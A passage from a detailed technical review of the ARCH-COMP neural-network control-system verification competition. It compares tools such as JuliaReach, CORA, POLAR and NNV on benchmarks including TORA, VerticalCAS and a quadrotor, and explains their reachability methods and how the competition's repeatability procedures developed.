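This was enough for cruise control, which JuliaReach verified in half a second. TORA took 34 minutes because the uncertainty in the arm's angle and velocity grows quickly, and JuliaReach had to split the initial set into 240 boxes. The unicycle needed 24 boxes and 100 seconds, but JuliaReach treated the disturbance w as an unknown constant, so the proof does not cover a disturbance that varies during the run.

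Verisig still turned the network into differential equations, but its developers had made the computation tighter and written a C++ version that can run in parallel. They made it tighter with two techniques for handling the error intervals of the Taylor models, which together form an upright box that is subject to the wrapping effect. "Preconditioning" expresses the set in coordinates that follow its orientation, so that the box fits more closely. "Shrink wrapping" enlarges the polynomial part just enough to cover the error box, so the next step can begin without a separate error. The developers credit these techniques with keeping the computed sets tight on TORA's sigmoid controller. This was the only supplied controller Verisig analysed, because it still could not handle ReLU.

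### The double pendulum and the airplane

The double pendulum is a second pendulum on top of the first. Each link has length L and carries a mass m at its end, and the network sets a torque for each link. The angles θ₁ and θ₂ measure how far the links lean from upright. With the same parameters as for the single pendulum, the equations of motion are

2θ₁″ + θ₂″ cos(θ₂ − θ₁) − θ₂′² sin(θ₂ − θ₁) − 4 sin θ₁ = 8T₁,

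θ₁″ cos(θ₂ − θ₁) + θ₂″ + θ₁′² sin(θ₂ − θ₁) − 2 sin θ₂ = 8T₂.

Each link's acceleration appears in both equations, so a torque on one link also moves the other. The two angles and two angular velocities all start between 1.0 and 1.3.

The benchmark has two controllers, "less robust" and "more robust", each with its own specification. With the less robust controller, which acts every 0.05 seconds, all four variables must stay between −1 and 1.7 for one second. With the more robust one, which acts every 0.02 seconds, they must stay between −0.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. JuliaReach falsified both specifications in 2021. It found a violation within five control periods for the less robust controller, starting from the highest corner of the initial set, and within seven for the more robust one, starting from the lowest corner.

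The organisers widened both ranges some time after the 2023 edition, in which Manzanas Lopez and colleagues still used the old ones. In the 2026 results of Sasaki and colleagues, the variables may range from −1.7 to 2 with the less robust controller and from −1.5 to 1.5 with the more robust one. CORA falsified the more robust controller and returned "unknown" for the less robust one. These results don't show which controller is better, because the less robust one may let a variable rise 0.7 above its highest starting value and the more robust one only 0.2. A tool could therefore falsify the more robust controller and verify the less robust one without contradiction.

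The airplane has twelve state variables: three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. The network reads all twelve every 0.1 seconds and sets three forces and three turning moments. The organisers chose a mass of 1 and equal moments of inertia, which reduces the equations for the rotation rates to p′ = Mx, q′ = My and r′ = Mz. The equations for the velocities remain nonlinear. The sideways velocity v, for instance, follows

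v′ = cos θ sin φ + Fy − ru + pw,

where u and w are the other two velocities and φ and θ are the roll and pitch angles. Position and rotation rates start at zero, and the velocities and angles start anywhere between 0 and 1. For two seconds, the sideways position y must stay within ±0.5 and all three angles within ±1.

No tool verified or falsified this problem in 2020. JuliaReach was the first to falsify it, in 2021, and took nine seconds. It started from the corner of the initial set where all velocities and angles equal 1, which is already the limit for the angles, so the pitch angle left its range immediately. The developers disregarded this violation because they wanted a less trivial one, and found that y exceeds its limit within four control periods. This happens because the airplane starts out moving sideways at about 1.27 per second, and at that speed it covers the permitted 0.5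 in 0.39 seconds. The 2026 edition allows y to go up to ±1, and CORA still falsified the specification.

NNV analysed both problems in 2020 and 2021. Its computed ranges exceeded the limits for one angular velocity of the double pendulum and for y on the airplane. NNV's developers attributed this to over-approximation both times, but JuliaReach's counterexamples, each from a single corner of the initial set, show that both specifications are false. By 2022, NNV's developers had also switched to a smaller initial set, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that NNV then falsified both specifications.

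### VerticalCAS and the pilot's choice

VerticalCAS is the only one of the seven problems with a human in the loop. An aircraft, the "ownship", is approaching an intruder that flies level. Once per second, a neural network gives the pilot one of nine advisories, such as "clear of conflict", "do not descend" or "climb at least 1500". (The unit is presumably feet per minute. All the reports give feet per second, which would be supersonic.) There are nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, with five hidden layers of 20 neurons each. Each network scores all nine advisories, and the pilot receives the one with the highest score.

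The pilot then picks an acceleration. For "do not descend", the permitted values are g/4, 7g/24 and g/3 upwards, where g is 32.2 feet per second squared. For "clear of conflict" they are −g/8, 0 and g/8. If h is the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, v the ownship's climb rate and a the chosen acceleration, then after one second

h becomes h − v − a/2, and v becomes v + a.

The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is initially descending towards it at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The specification requires the vertical distance to exceed 100 feet at each of the next ten steps, for every choice the pilot may make. With three options per step, each starting state allows up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences of choices.

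Most tools cannot follow so many branches, so the organisers let a tool assume that the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, or always the "worst" one, which brings the aircraft closest together. A violation under either assumption falsifies the original specification, because the pilot may make those choices. But a "verified" result under the middle choice covers only a pilot who always makes that choice.

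VenMAS was the only tool that checked all the choices. It needed between 1.3 and 4.2 seconds for each climb rate.

| Initial climb rate (feet per second) | All choices: VenMAS, 2020 | Middle choice: CORA, 2026 | Worst choice: CORA, 2026 | Middle or worst choice: NNV, 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | verified | verified | verified | falsified |
| −22.5 | falsified | verified | falsified | falsified |
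| −25.5 | falsified | falsified | falsified | falsified |
| −28.5 | falsified | falsified | falsified | falsified |

At −22.5, the result depends on which acceleration the pilot chooses. In VenMAS's counterexample, the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, and the vertical distance shrinks to 110.5, 100.1 and then 97.7 feet. The pilot accelerates at g/4 at every step, the weakest climb allowed. With the middle value, 7g/24, and the same advisories, the distances are 111.2, 102.8 and 103.8 feet. The smallest distance is therefore 2.8 feet above the 100-foot limit with the middle value and 2.3 feet below it with the weakest.

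At these four climb rates, considering only the worst choice of acceleration gives the same verdicts as considering all choices. This need not be true in general, because the worst choice is determined one step at a time, and a different acceleration now could lead the networks to give a less helpful advisory later.

NNV's verdict for a climb rate of −19.5 contradicts VenMAS's proof. In both years, NNV's developers reported that the system becomes unsafe after a few steps at every climb rate, under both the middle and the worst choice. In 2022 they reported three safe cases, the same three that CORA verified. The reports do not explain the change, but the later verdicts agree with those of two other tools, so the earlier ones were probably wrong.

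A "falsified" result also does not establish a near mid-air collision, because the specification checks only the vertical distance. A near mid-air collision requires the aircraft to be within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The aircraft start 25 seconds from meeting, so after the ten steps they are still 15 seconds from meeting. To be within 500 feet at that point, they would have to approach each other at less than 34 feet per second, or about 20 knots. The counterexamples show aircraft at nearly the same height but some horizontal distance apart, with VerticalCAS already correcting their course. In VenMAS's results, the ownship always leaves the forbidden band within the ten steps.

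### The results of both years

A dash in the table means no result. NNV took part in both years, and its outcomes were the same in both unless the table shows a difference.

| Benchmark | NNV (2020, 2021) | OVERT (2020) | ReachNN\* (2020) | VenMAS (2020) | JuliaReach (2021) | Verisig (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | unknown in 2020, verified in 2021 | reachable sets for 35 steps; 377 s | verified for a distilled network; 529 s | verified; 29 s | verified; 0.5 s | verified for its own network and part of the initial set |
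| TORA, ReLU | unknown | no violation in 16 steps; 10 h | verified for a distilled network; 1,226 s | verified; 35 s | verified; 34 min | – |
| TORA, other controllers | unknown | – | verified (ReLU/tanh); 1,583 s | – | – | reachable sets (sigmoid) |
| Unicycle | out of memory | reachable sets for 21 steps; 17 h 45 min | – | verified; 37 s | verified; 100 s | – |
| VerticalCAS | falsified | – | – | verified for one climb rate, falsified for three | falsified for the middle choice; 1 s | – |
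| Single pendulum | falsified | falsified; 70 s | – | falsified; 0.3 s | falsified; 0.5 s | – |
| Double pendulum, less robust | unknown | – | – | – | falsified; 46 s | – |
| Double pendulum, more robust | unknown | – | – | – | falsified; 40 s | – |
| Airplane | unknown | – | out of memory | – | falsified; 9 s | – |

The tools' results agree most closely on the single pendulum. OVERT and VenMAS both found that the discrete-time version violates its specification at step 10 and satisfies it from step 11 on. NNV and JuliaReach also found a violation around that time in the continuous version. These four tools have little in common, so an error in one method is unlikely to explain the agreement.

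Cruise control is the only problem on which every tool has a result, but the tools analysed different versions of it. ReachNN\* analysed a distilled network. Verisig analysed a tanh network and restricted the lead car's position and both cars' speeds. This leaves about 1/320 of the initial set, if the printed limit of 30.05 for the lead car's speed is a misprint for 32.05. VenMAS proved the property in discrete time. OVERT did not check the property, because its developers considered it a specification for the continuous system. Only NNV and JuliaReach verified the original problem, both in 2021, and NNV's developers gave no running time.

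### Discrete steps change the system

OVERT's developers warn in the 2020 report by Johnson and colleagues that their results "cannot be directly compared" with those for continuous time. The difference can be large for TORA. In continuous time, the spring alone makes the cart swing back and forth with constant amplitude. Euler integration with a step of one second, TORA's control period, multiplies the amplitude by √2 at every step, or about a thousandfold in 20 steps. The rotating arm changes the cart's velocity by at most 0.1 per step, too little to prevent this growth. When OVERT's developers simulated the discretized version with the supplied controller, the values reached the hundreds.

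They therefore chose a step of 0.1 seconds. The spring's amplitude still grows by a factor of 2.7 in 20 seconds with this step, so the system was less stable than the original and harder to analyse. After ten hours of computing, OVERT had covered 16 steps, or 1.6 of the 20 seconds.

VenMAS verified TORA for the full 20 seconds, also using Euler integration. Its developers mention the control period of one second but not the integration step. The step must have been shorter than one second, because with a one-second step the cart leaves the safe range by the third step from every starting state.

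The unicycle raises a similar question, because VenMAS and JuliaReach both have "verified" in the table but evidently verified cars that move differently. VenMAS proved that the car is in the goal box after 24 steps, which is 4.8 seconds if each step lasts one control period. In JuliaReach's simulations of the continuous-time car, the car reaches the box only at the end of the ten seconds. VenMAS also proved that the car is outside the box at step 15 for some starting states, and it reached no conclusion for steps 16 to 23 within its 30-minute limit.

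### Different computers and gaps in the results

Each team still used its own computer. In 2020, clock speeds ranged from 2.2 GHz for NNV to 4.2 GHz for VenMAS, and ReachNN\* also had a graphics card. The differences were far greater in 2021, when JuliaReach ran on an Intel Core i5-5200U, a laptop processor, with 8 GB of memory, and Verisig ran on a 40-core Xeon machine with 755 GB. JuliaReach had the smallest computer and settled the most problems. Neither Verisig's developers nor NNV's published running times in 2021, so that year's report can't be used to compare running times between tools.

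Even JuliaReach's own times are hard to compare from one year to the next. In 2022 its developers reran the double pendulum problem with the same parameters on a newer laptop. The time fell from 46 to 11 seconds for the less robust controller and from 40 to 2 seconds for the more robust one. A faster processor alone would have shortened both times by about the same factor, so something else must have changed too.

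Many of the gaps in the table exist because the tools lacked the necessary features. ReachNN\* could handle only networks with a single output, which ruled out the unicycle, and only continuous time, which ruled out VerticalCAS. VenMAS supported only ReLU, and its developers considered the double pendulum and the airplane too nonlinear to attempt. In 2020, NNV was the only tool that could handle both continuous and discrete time.

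Johnson and colleagues reported in 2021 that the teams had also interpreted the specifications or normalisation differently in two unnamed benchmarks. The airplane benchmark may be one of them, since NNV's developers give the limits for y as −1 and 1, twice the official ones. The 2020 report also mistakenly gave time steps as seconds, requiring the continuous-time pendulum to stay in its safe range from 10 to 20 seconds. The 2021 report corrected this to 0.5 to 1 second.

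Manzanas Lopez and colleagues later reported a 60 percent success rate for 2021 but did not explain how they calculated it. Crediting JuliaReach with seven benchmarks, NNV with three and Verisig with two gives 12 out of 21, or 57 percent. That count includes NNV's doubtful verdict on VerticalCAS, Verisig's proof for its own controller, and a TORA result for which Verisig's developers stated no verdict.

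## 2022: methods that keep track of how the control depends on the state

JuliaReach and NNV returned in 2022, Verisig did not, and CORA and POLAR entered for the first time. NNV had used CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, to analyse the plant since 2019, and CORA's developers had now added a method for networks. POLAR comes from the developers of ReachNN\*. The organisers kept the seven problems of the previous two years and added three: a quadrotor, the attitude control of a rotating rigid body, and the docking of a spacecraft.

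Manzanas Lopez and colleagues published the results in their report on 13 December 2022. According to its abstract, the results "significantly outperform those of any previous year". Much of the success of both new tools comes from how they link each control to the state that produced it.

### What a tool loses without the link

Suppose a system has one state variable x that changes in steps. At each step the controller computes u = −x, and the next state is x + u. Wherever the system starts, it is at zero after one step.

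Suppose x starts between −1 and 1. A tool that stores only ranges computes that u also lies between −1 and 1. It adds the two ranges and gets [−2, 2], because it must include the case x = 1 and u = 1, which the controller never produces. The range doubles at every step, so after ten steps it is [−1024, 1024].

A tool that tracks how the control depends on the state writes the state as x = α and the control as u = −α, where α is any number between −1 and 1. The next state is x + u = α − α = 0. For a real network, the tool must add an error term, for example u = −α + 0.1β, with β also between −1 and 1, so the next state is 0.1β. As long as the error bound stays the same, the computed range is [−0.1, 0.1] after every step.

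Sherlock and ReachNN\* already kept track of how the control depends on the state, by replacing the whole network with one polynomial in the state. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021) argue in *POLAR* that this approach does not scale beyond a few input dimensions. JuliaReach loses part of the dependence when it converts Taylor models to zonotopes. CORA and POLAR approximate the network layer by layer, one neuron at a time. A neuron's activation function has a single input, the weighted sum, so it is much easier to approximate than the whole network.

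### CORA's polynomial zonotopes

Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, describe CORA's method. Like the zonotopes in JuliaReach, a polynomial zonotope has a centre c and generators, here called g and r, but it also allows powers and products of the coefficients. It contains all points

c + m₁g₁ + … + mₕgₕ + β₁r₁ + … + β_q r_q,

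where each m is a product of powers of α₁ to αₚ, such as α₁³α₂, and every α and β lies between −1 and 1. The same α can appear in several terms, and this is how CORA records that two quantities depend on each other. Each β appears in only one term and usually stands for an error. One of the paper's examples is the set

(4, 4) + (2, 0)α₁ + (1, 2)α₂ + (2, 2)α₁³α₂ + (1, 0)β₁.

Polynomial zonotopes can be curved. For example, the parabola of points (a, a²) is a polynomial zonotope with the single coefficient α = a, whereas JuliaReach would have to enclose it in a rectangle.

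CORA computes a layer's weighted sums exactly. For each neuron it then estimates the range [l, u] of the input and replaces the activation function on that range with a quadratic polynomial g. For a ReLU neuron whose input can be positive or negative, one option is the polynomial with

g(l) = 0, g′(l) = 0 and g(u) = u.

For l = −1 and u = 1 this gives g(x) = (x + 1)²/4, the same polynomial that ReachNN\*'s Bernstein formula gives for degree 2. It is exact at both ends and too high by 0.25 at the kink. CORA therefore has to subtract something between 0 and 0.25. If the neuron's input is x = α, its output becomes

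0.125 + 0.5α + 0.25α² + 0.125β.

The output is still a function of α, with a remaining uncertainty of 0.25. JuliaReach's straight-line version leaves an uncertainty of 0.5.

A straight line is sometimes a better choice than the quadratic. If the input lies between −0.1 and 1, the quadratic given by the same three conditions leaves an uncertainty of 0.21, while a straight line leaves 0.09. Kochdumper and colleagues note that their formula loses accuracy on such lopsided ranges. They suggest trying several approximations in parallel and keeping the one with the smallest error.

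For sigmoid and tanh, CORA usually fits the quadratic to ten sample points by least squares. The fit guarantees nothing between these points, so CORA bounds the error separately. The slopes of both the activation function and the quadratic are bounded, which limits how fast the difference between them can change. CORA evaluates this difference at points so close together that it can change by at most 0.001 from one to the next, and widens the observed range by 0.001 on each side. ReLU requires no sampling, because the difference is a quadratic on either side of zero and its extremes lie at the ends of these two pieces or at a turning point.

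The method needs much more computation in deep networks because each quadratic doubles the polynomial's degree. With six uncertain variables and three layers, the polynomial can reach degree 8 and have 3,003 terms. CORA can shorten the polynomial by enclosing the set in a simpler one after each layer, or it can use straight lines instead of quadratics in some layers, which adds no new α terms. When a β is squared or multiplied by another coefficient, CORA by design replaces the product with a new β that has no link to the original factors.

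After the last layer, the states and the controls are polynomials in the same α's, and CORA combines them into one set of pairs (x, u). In the one-variable example, this set is the line segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), whereas separate ranges for x and u would give a whole square. CORA then treats u as an extra state variable with u′ = 0, since the control stays constant until the next reading. It computes the reachable set of this larger system for one control period, drops u and starts the next round.

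### POLAR's Taylor models

POLAR represents every set as a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an error interval. The polynomial's variables are the coordinates of the run's starting state, so at any time the polynomial approximates the state reached from each starting state, and the interval bounds the error.

ReachNN\* had failed on the airplane because polynomials in 12 inputs have too many terms, but a polynomial of degree k for a single neuron has only k + 1. For each neuron, POLAR can use either a Taylor polynomial, computed from the function's derivatives at the centre of the range, or a Bernstein polynomial, which needs only function values.

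POLAR inserts the neuron's uncertain input into both polynomials and keeps the one that gives the narrower final error interval. The polynomial that fits the activation function more closely can give a wider one, because the input already contains an error and a steeper polynomial magnifies it more. Huang and colleagues give an example of this with a sigmoid.

ReLU has no derivative at zero, so POLAR relies on the Bernstein polynomial there. ReachNN\* bounded the error of its polynomials by sampling, which overestimates it. POLAR's developers found the exact maximum error for ReLU and first used it in the 2022 competition. Because ReLU is convex, its Bernstein polynomial never lies below it, and the gap is largest at the kink, where ReLU is zero. The maximum error is therefore the polynomial's value at zero. With a polynomial of degree 2, the uncertainty is 0.25 for inputs between −1 and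 1, as with CORA, and 0.08 for inputs between −0.1 and 1, slightly less than with the straight line.

POLAR's second technique, symbolic remainders, reduces the overestimation that builds up as error intervals pass from layer to layer. Suppose two neurons have errors e₁ and e₂, each between −0.1 and 0.1. The next layer computes the sum and the difference of the two values, and the layer after it does the same again. Without activation functions, the final errors are 2e₁ and 2e₂, so each lies within ±0.2. A tool that computes a new box after each layer gets ±0.2 after the first and ±0.4 after the second. This is the wrapping effect again, now inside the network. POLAR avoids it by storing the original interval with the matrices that transform it, and multiplying the matrices together before applying them to the interval.

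The extra work grows with the square of the number of layers, which matters little for controllers with at most five hidden layers. CORA gets a similar benefit from its β terms because it multiplies their vectors by the weights without enclosing the result in a box. POLAR still turns the stored errors into a box at the end of each pass through the network.

### The quadrotor

The quadrotor was the largest problem that any tool verified in 2022. It has twelve state variables: the position north (x₁) and east (x₂), the altitude (x₃), three velocities (x₄ to x₆), the roll, pitch and yaw angles (x₇ to x₉) and their rates (x₁₀ to x₁₂). The controller has three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons and sets three control inputs every 0.1 seconds. The altitude follows

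x₃′ = x₄ sin x₈ − x₅ sin x₇ cos x₈ − x₆ cos x₇ cos x₈,

and the vertical velocity, which is positive downwards, follows

x₆′ = x₁₁x₄ − x₁₀x₅ + g cos x₈ cos x₇ − g − u₁/m,

with g = 9.81 and m = 1.4. When the quadrotor is level and not rotating, u₁ = 0 keeps its vertical velocity constant. The other two inputs tilt it. The organisers set the yaw torque to zero and chose equal moments of inertia for roll and pitch. As a result, the yaw rate stays at zero and the equations for the other two rates simplify to x₁₀′ = u₂/0.054 and x₁₁′ = u₃/0.054.

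All positions and velocities start between −0.4 and 0.4, and all angles and rates start at zero. The controller has to bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there. The run lasts five seconds, or 50 control steps, but the specification gives no time by which the quadrotor must arrive. Huang and colleagues count the goal as reached if the whole computed set lies inside the target range at the last step. The range of altitudes must shrink from 0.8 wide at the start to at most 0.12 at the end, which leaves little room for overestimation.

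They also used this problem to test what each of POLAR's techniques contributes. With a smaller initial set (±0.05 instead of ±0.4), plain Taylor models of order 3 gave an error interval for the altitude 0.00052 wide after 50 steps. Adding the Bernstein polynomials reduced the width only to 0.00050, but adding symbolic remainders reduced it to 0.000065, an eighth of the original width.

On the full initial set, the analysis reached step 50 only with both techniques and polynomials of order 4. The error interval was 0.037 wide, nearly a third of the goal. POLAR used Bernstein polynomials for only 3.25 percent of the 9,600 neuron evaluations in that run, but the analysis failed without them. The techniques don't slow the analysis overall, because smaller sets take less time to process. With ±0.2 and order 4, the time fell from 761 to 396 seconds.

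In the competition, POLAR verified the quadrotor in 647 seconds and CORA in 66 minutes. CORA used a quadratic approximation for the first nonlinear layer and linear approximations for the rest. JuliaReach was not precise enough to verify the property for the full initial set, but it took 14 seconds to verify it for a smaller set, with each of the six uncertain variables limited to ±0.004. This is a hundredth of the required range in each variable, or 10⁻¹² of the full set by volume. NNV could not verify the property.

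Huang and colleagues' paper also includes the quadrotor and attitude-control problems, with the same equations and initial sets and with controllers they had trained themselves. POLAR's developers therefore had experience with these problems, which makes CORA's success on the quadrotor the more informative of the two results.

### Were the results better than in 2021?

| Benchmark | JuliaReach | NNV | CORA | POLAR |
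|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | verified; under 1 s | verified; 19 s | verified; 2.6 s | verified; 1.9 s |
| TORA, ReLU | verified; 34 min | not verified | verified; 11 s | verified; 502 s |
| TORA, sigmoid | verified; 7 s | not verified | verified; 11 s | verified; 0.4 s |
| TORA, ReLU/tanh | verified; 2 s | verified; 77 min | verified; 12 s | verified; 0.1 s |
| Unicycle | verified; 93 s | not verified | verified; 3.9 s | verified; 4.8 s |
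| VerticalCAS, middle or worst choice | falsified for two climb rates (middle choice only); 1 s | 3 cases verified, 5 falsified | 3 cases verified, 5 falsified | – |
| Single pendulum | falsified; 0.5 s | falsified; 1.5 s | falsified; 1.0 s | falsified; 0.1 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust | falsified; 11 s | falsified; 23 s | falsified; 0.8 s | falsified; 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, more robust | falsified; 2 s | falsified; 23 s | falsified; 0.6 s | falsified; 0.2 s |
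| Airplane | falsified; 9 s | falsified; 7 s | falsified; 1.5 s | falsified; 0.1 s |
| Attitude control | verified; 3 s | not verified | verified; 1.6 s | verified; 10.5 s |
| Quadrotor | verified only for a smaller initial set | not verified | verified; 66 min | verified; 647 s |
| Docking | verified only for a smaller initial set | not verified | unknown | unknown |

The claimed large improvement was mostly in the number of tools that solved each problem, and much less in the number of problems solved. JuliaReach alone had already reached a verdict on all seven older problems in 2021, although for TORA only with the ReLU controller and for VerticalCAS only with the middle choice. The main new verdicts on these problems were for TORA's other two controllers. No tool had stated a verdict on either in 2021, and in 2020 ReachNN\* had verified only the ReLU/tanh controller. The organisers now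 printed the target, which is to bring x₁ between −0.1 and 0.2 and x₂ between −0.9 and −0.6 within five seconds, and three tools verified both controllers.

In 2021, the tools' developers reported verdicts for 11 of the 21 combinations of tool and benchmark, or 52 percent. On the same seven benchmarks in 2022, they solved 25 of 28, or 89 percent, even without crediting NNV for verifying one of TORA's three controllers. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report a smaller rise, from 60 to 75 percent. Their 2022 figure seems to include the three new benchmarks, since counting all ten in the same way gives 30 of 40, or 75 percent.

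Some of this increase came from falsifying specifications, which does not require better ways of computing reachable sets. NNV gained its verdicts on the double pendulum and the airplane by starting from a smaller initial set, which is enough to find a violation. CORA found its violations on the pendulums and the airplane in random simulations, without computing reachable sets, and POLAR started from a single corner state. A fair test of the new methods therefore has to use the problems that the tools verified.

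On those problems, the number of boxes each tool had to split the initial set into is better evidence than the running time, because it does not depend on the computer. For TORA's ReLU controller, JuliaReach needed 240 boxes, POLAR needed 36 and CORA needed no splitting. For the unicycle, JuliaReach needed 24 boxes, and neither of the new tools had to split. For TORA's ReLU/tanh controller, NNV needed 768 boxes, while CORA and POLAR verified it without splitting.

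NNV and CORA are useful to compare because both use CORA's software for the plant. In 2021, NNV's developers had tried the unicycle problem with ordinary zonotopes for the plant and then with polynomial zonotopes. Johnson and colleagues report that NNV ran out of memory both times. CORA, which also uses polynomial zonotopes for the network, verified the problem in four seconds. Settings and software versions may have differed too, but the result suggests that a more precise set for the plant helps little if the tool doesn't keep track of how the control depends on the state when it analyzes the network.

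The running times are less reliable because each team again used its own computer, from an Apple M1 with 8 GB of memory for POLAR to a 12-core AMD Ryzen 9 with 64 GB for NNV. JuliaReach's developers may also have reused their 2021 times for TORA's ReLU controller, the single pendulum and the airplane, since these are unchanged even though the developers had moved to a newer laptop. Even so, a change of computer is unlikely to explain the gap between 34 minutes and 11 seconds on TORA.

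### Comparisons by the tools' developers

Kochdumper and colleagues compared CORA with six other tools on 18 controllers, five with ReLU and 13 with sigmoid or tanh. They ran CORA on a 2.9 GHz quad-core computer and took the other tools' times from published papers, so that each tool had settings chosen by its own developers. Co-author Christian Schilling also develops JuliaReach.

CORA verified 17 of the 18 controllers and was the fastest tool on 15. It took 13 seconds for TORA with ReLU, against 30 for Sherlock and 2,040 for JuliaReach, and 3 seconds for the unicycle, against 526 for Sherlock and 93 for JuliaReach. For cruise control with a tanh controller, it took 2 seconds, against 312 for POLAR and 1,512 for Verisig 2.0. CORA's one failure was a tanh controller for a system with two state variables, which only POLAR verified, in 3 seconds. JuliaReach was slightly faster on cruise control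 with ReLU, and three tools tied at one second on the single pendulum. The comparison lists the single pendulum and the airplane as verified, so it presumably used different initial sets or specifications from those in the competition, where both controllers fail.

The times come from different computers, so small differences mean little. Verisig 2.0 took 1,512 seconds for the tanh cruise controller in its developers' paper, but 5,045 seconds when Huang and colleagues ran it. A threefold difference could explain CORA's lead over Sherlock on TORA, but not its lead over POLAR and Verisig 2.0 on cruise control.

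Kochdumper and colleagues attribute the slower times of Verisig 2.0 and POLAR to the rapid growth of the error intervals in Taylor models. They support this with a test on small random networks of 50 neurons, where polynomial zonotopes enclosed the outputs more tightly than zonotopes, star sets or Taylor models. But the test used Verisig 2.0's Taylor models and did not include POLAR's symbolic remainders, which are meant to slow this growth.

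The paper also reports tests of CORA on networks without a plant, run on the same machine as VNN-COMP. On five problems from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, CORA took between 0.16 and 0.43 seconds, and a competing tool, nnenum, was faster on four of them. CORA therefore has a large lead only in the closed loop, where the link between state and control matters.

Huang and colleagues took the opposite approach when they tested POLAR, the predecessor of *POLAR-Express*. They ran the rival tools themselves on one computer, with an added graphics card for ReachNN\*. POLAR solved all 28 of their test cases and was on average eight times faster than the next best tool. Using one computer largely removes differences in hardware, but a competitor still ran the other tools.

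## 2023: the same computer for every tool

In 2023 the organisers ran CORA, JuliaReach and NNV on one server, so for the first time no team timed its tool on its own computer. POLAR, which had recorded fast times in 2022, did not return and so was not timed on the server. The ten benchmarks and their specifications stayed the same.

### Two new verdicts

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues claim that two of the three tools verified more instances than in 2022, but the results support this only for NNV. In 2022, NNV had verified TORA only with the ReLU/tanh controller. In 2023, it also verified TORA with the ReLU controller, in 22 seconds, and with the sigmoid controller, in 68 minutes. The researchers attribute this improvement to tighter sets for the plant and a faster but coarser option for the network.

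The second tool is presumably CORA, because the report credits CORA's new features with verifying the quadrotor. CORA had already verified it in 2022, but that took 66 minutes, compared with 6 in 2023. Straight-line approximations of all the neurons were still too coarse for this problem, and CORA now had a method that refines them automatically.

The organisers give an overall success rate of 78.3 percent, up from 75 percent in 2022. They don't explain how they counted, but the figure fits if each controller and each VerticalCAS case counts as one instance, giving 20 per tool. CORA verified or falsified 19, NNV 16 and JuliaReach 12, for a total of 47 out of 60. In 2022 the same three tools verified or falsified 45 out of 60, which is 75 percent. On this count, the entire increase comes from NNV's two TORA results.

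The table shows each tool's time in 2022, on its developers' computer, and in 2023, on the server.

| Benchmark | CORA | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2.6 s → 5.7 s | under 1 s → 0.5 s | 19 s → 25 s |
| TORA, ReLU | 11 s → 25 s | 34 min → 25 min | not verified → 22 s |
| TORA, sigmoid | 11 s → 12 s | 7 s → 5 s | not verified → 68 min |
| TORA, ReLU/tanh | 12 s → 15 s | 2 s → 1.5 s | 77 min → 36 min |
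| Unicycle | 3.9 s → 12.7 s | 93 s → 61 s | not verified |
| Single pendulum | 1.0 s → 2.6 s | 0.5 s → 0.5 s | 1.5 s → 2.9 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust | 0.8 s → 6.2 s | 11 s → 5.3 s | 23 s → 43 s |
| Double pendulum, more robust | 0.6 s → 3.1 s | 2 s → 1.1 s | 23 s → 45 s |
| Airplane | 1.5 s → 10.9 s | 9 s → 4.8 s | 7 s → 42 s |
| Attitude control | 1.6 s → 8.2 s | 3 s → 1.0 s | not verified |
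| Quadrotor | 66 min → 6 min | smaller initial set only | not verified |
| Docking | unknown | smaller initial set only | not verified |

JuliaReach became faster on almost every problem, while CORA and NNV became slower on most. These changes were partly due to the computers. In 2022, JuliaReach ran on a 1.8 GHz laptop and NNV on a 3.7 GHz desktop processor, according to that year's report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues. A server's many cores do not speed up a program that uses only one. On attitude control, CORA was about twice as fast as JuliaReach in 2022 and eight times slower in 2023, so the older times were unreliable for judging which tool was faster.

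CORA also did more computation in 2023, because it began using reachability analysis to confirm violations found by simulation. On the single pendulum, the simulations took 0.5 seconds and the confirmation took 2.1 seconds.

Two of CORA's times are uncertain. Its results table gives 3.1 seconds for the airplane and 10.8 for attitude control, whereas the summary table gives 10.9 and 8.2. The summary table is probably right, because the airplane row in CORA's table exactly repeats the figures for the more robust double pendulum.

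No tool solved the docking problem. For 40 seconds, the spacecraft must not fly faster than 0.2 plus 0.002054 times its distance from its target. Along each of two axes, it starts 70 to 106 away with a velocity of up to 0.28 in either direction. At the nearest corner the distance is 99, so the limit is 0.403, and the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396. A tool that overestimates the speed by 2 percent at the start can't prove the specification. JuliaReach succeeded only on about four millionths of the required initial set by volume, with starting velocities of at most 0.01 and positions between 87 and 89, where the speed is far below the limit.

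### From a zip file to the public archive

ARCH-COMP has evaluated repeatability since 2017. *ARCH-COMP22 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Johnson, 2022) counts 25 tools whose developers submitted code through a Git repository. Johnson gave each tool a pass or a fail on repeatability. The AINNCS running times still came from the teams' own machines.

The automated system that replaced this procedure was new in 2023, according to Johnson (2023), in *ARCH-COMP23 Repeatability Evaluation Report*. It relies on Docker, a program that packages software together with the libraries it needs, so that it runs in the same environment on any suitable machine. Holzinger and Ladner (2026), in *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, describe the current procedure:

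1. The team writes a Dockerfile, which is a list of instructions for installing the tool and everything it depends on. Docker builds an image from it.
2. The team uploads a zip file with the Dockerfile and the scripts that run the benchmarks.
3. The submission server stores the file, puts it in a queue and sends it to a second machine, which runs the tool in an isolated container.
4. The tool saves its plots and a table of its results in a folder. The website displays the results and a log of the whole run.
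5. The team checks both. If something failed or looks wrong, the team can change the submission and start again.
6. Once the team confirms the results, it can publish them, and the code and results go into a public Git archive.

The archive has a folder for each year, category and tool. Every folder contains a script that repeats the whole evaluation, along with the server's results for reference. Since 2023, the AINNCS teams have had to submit their tools before the category report is written. The 2023 report still contains some incorrectly copied numbers, as CORA's two tables show. *ARCH-COMP’25 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Ladner, 2025) describes a newer function that exports the results from the website as tables.

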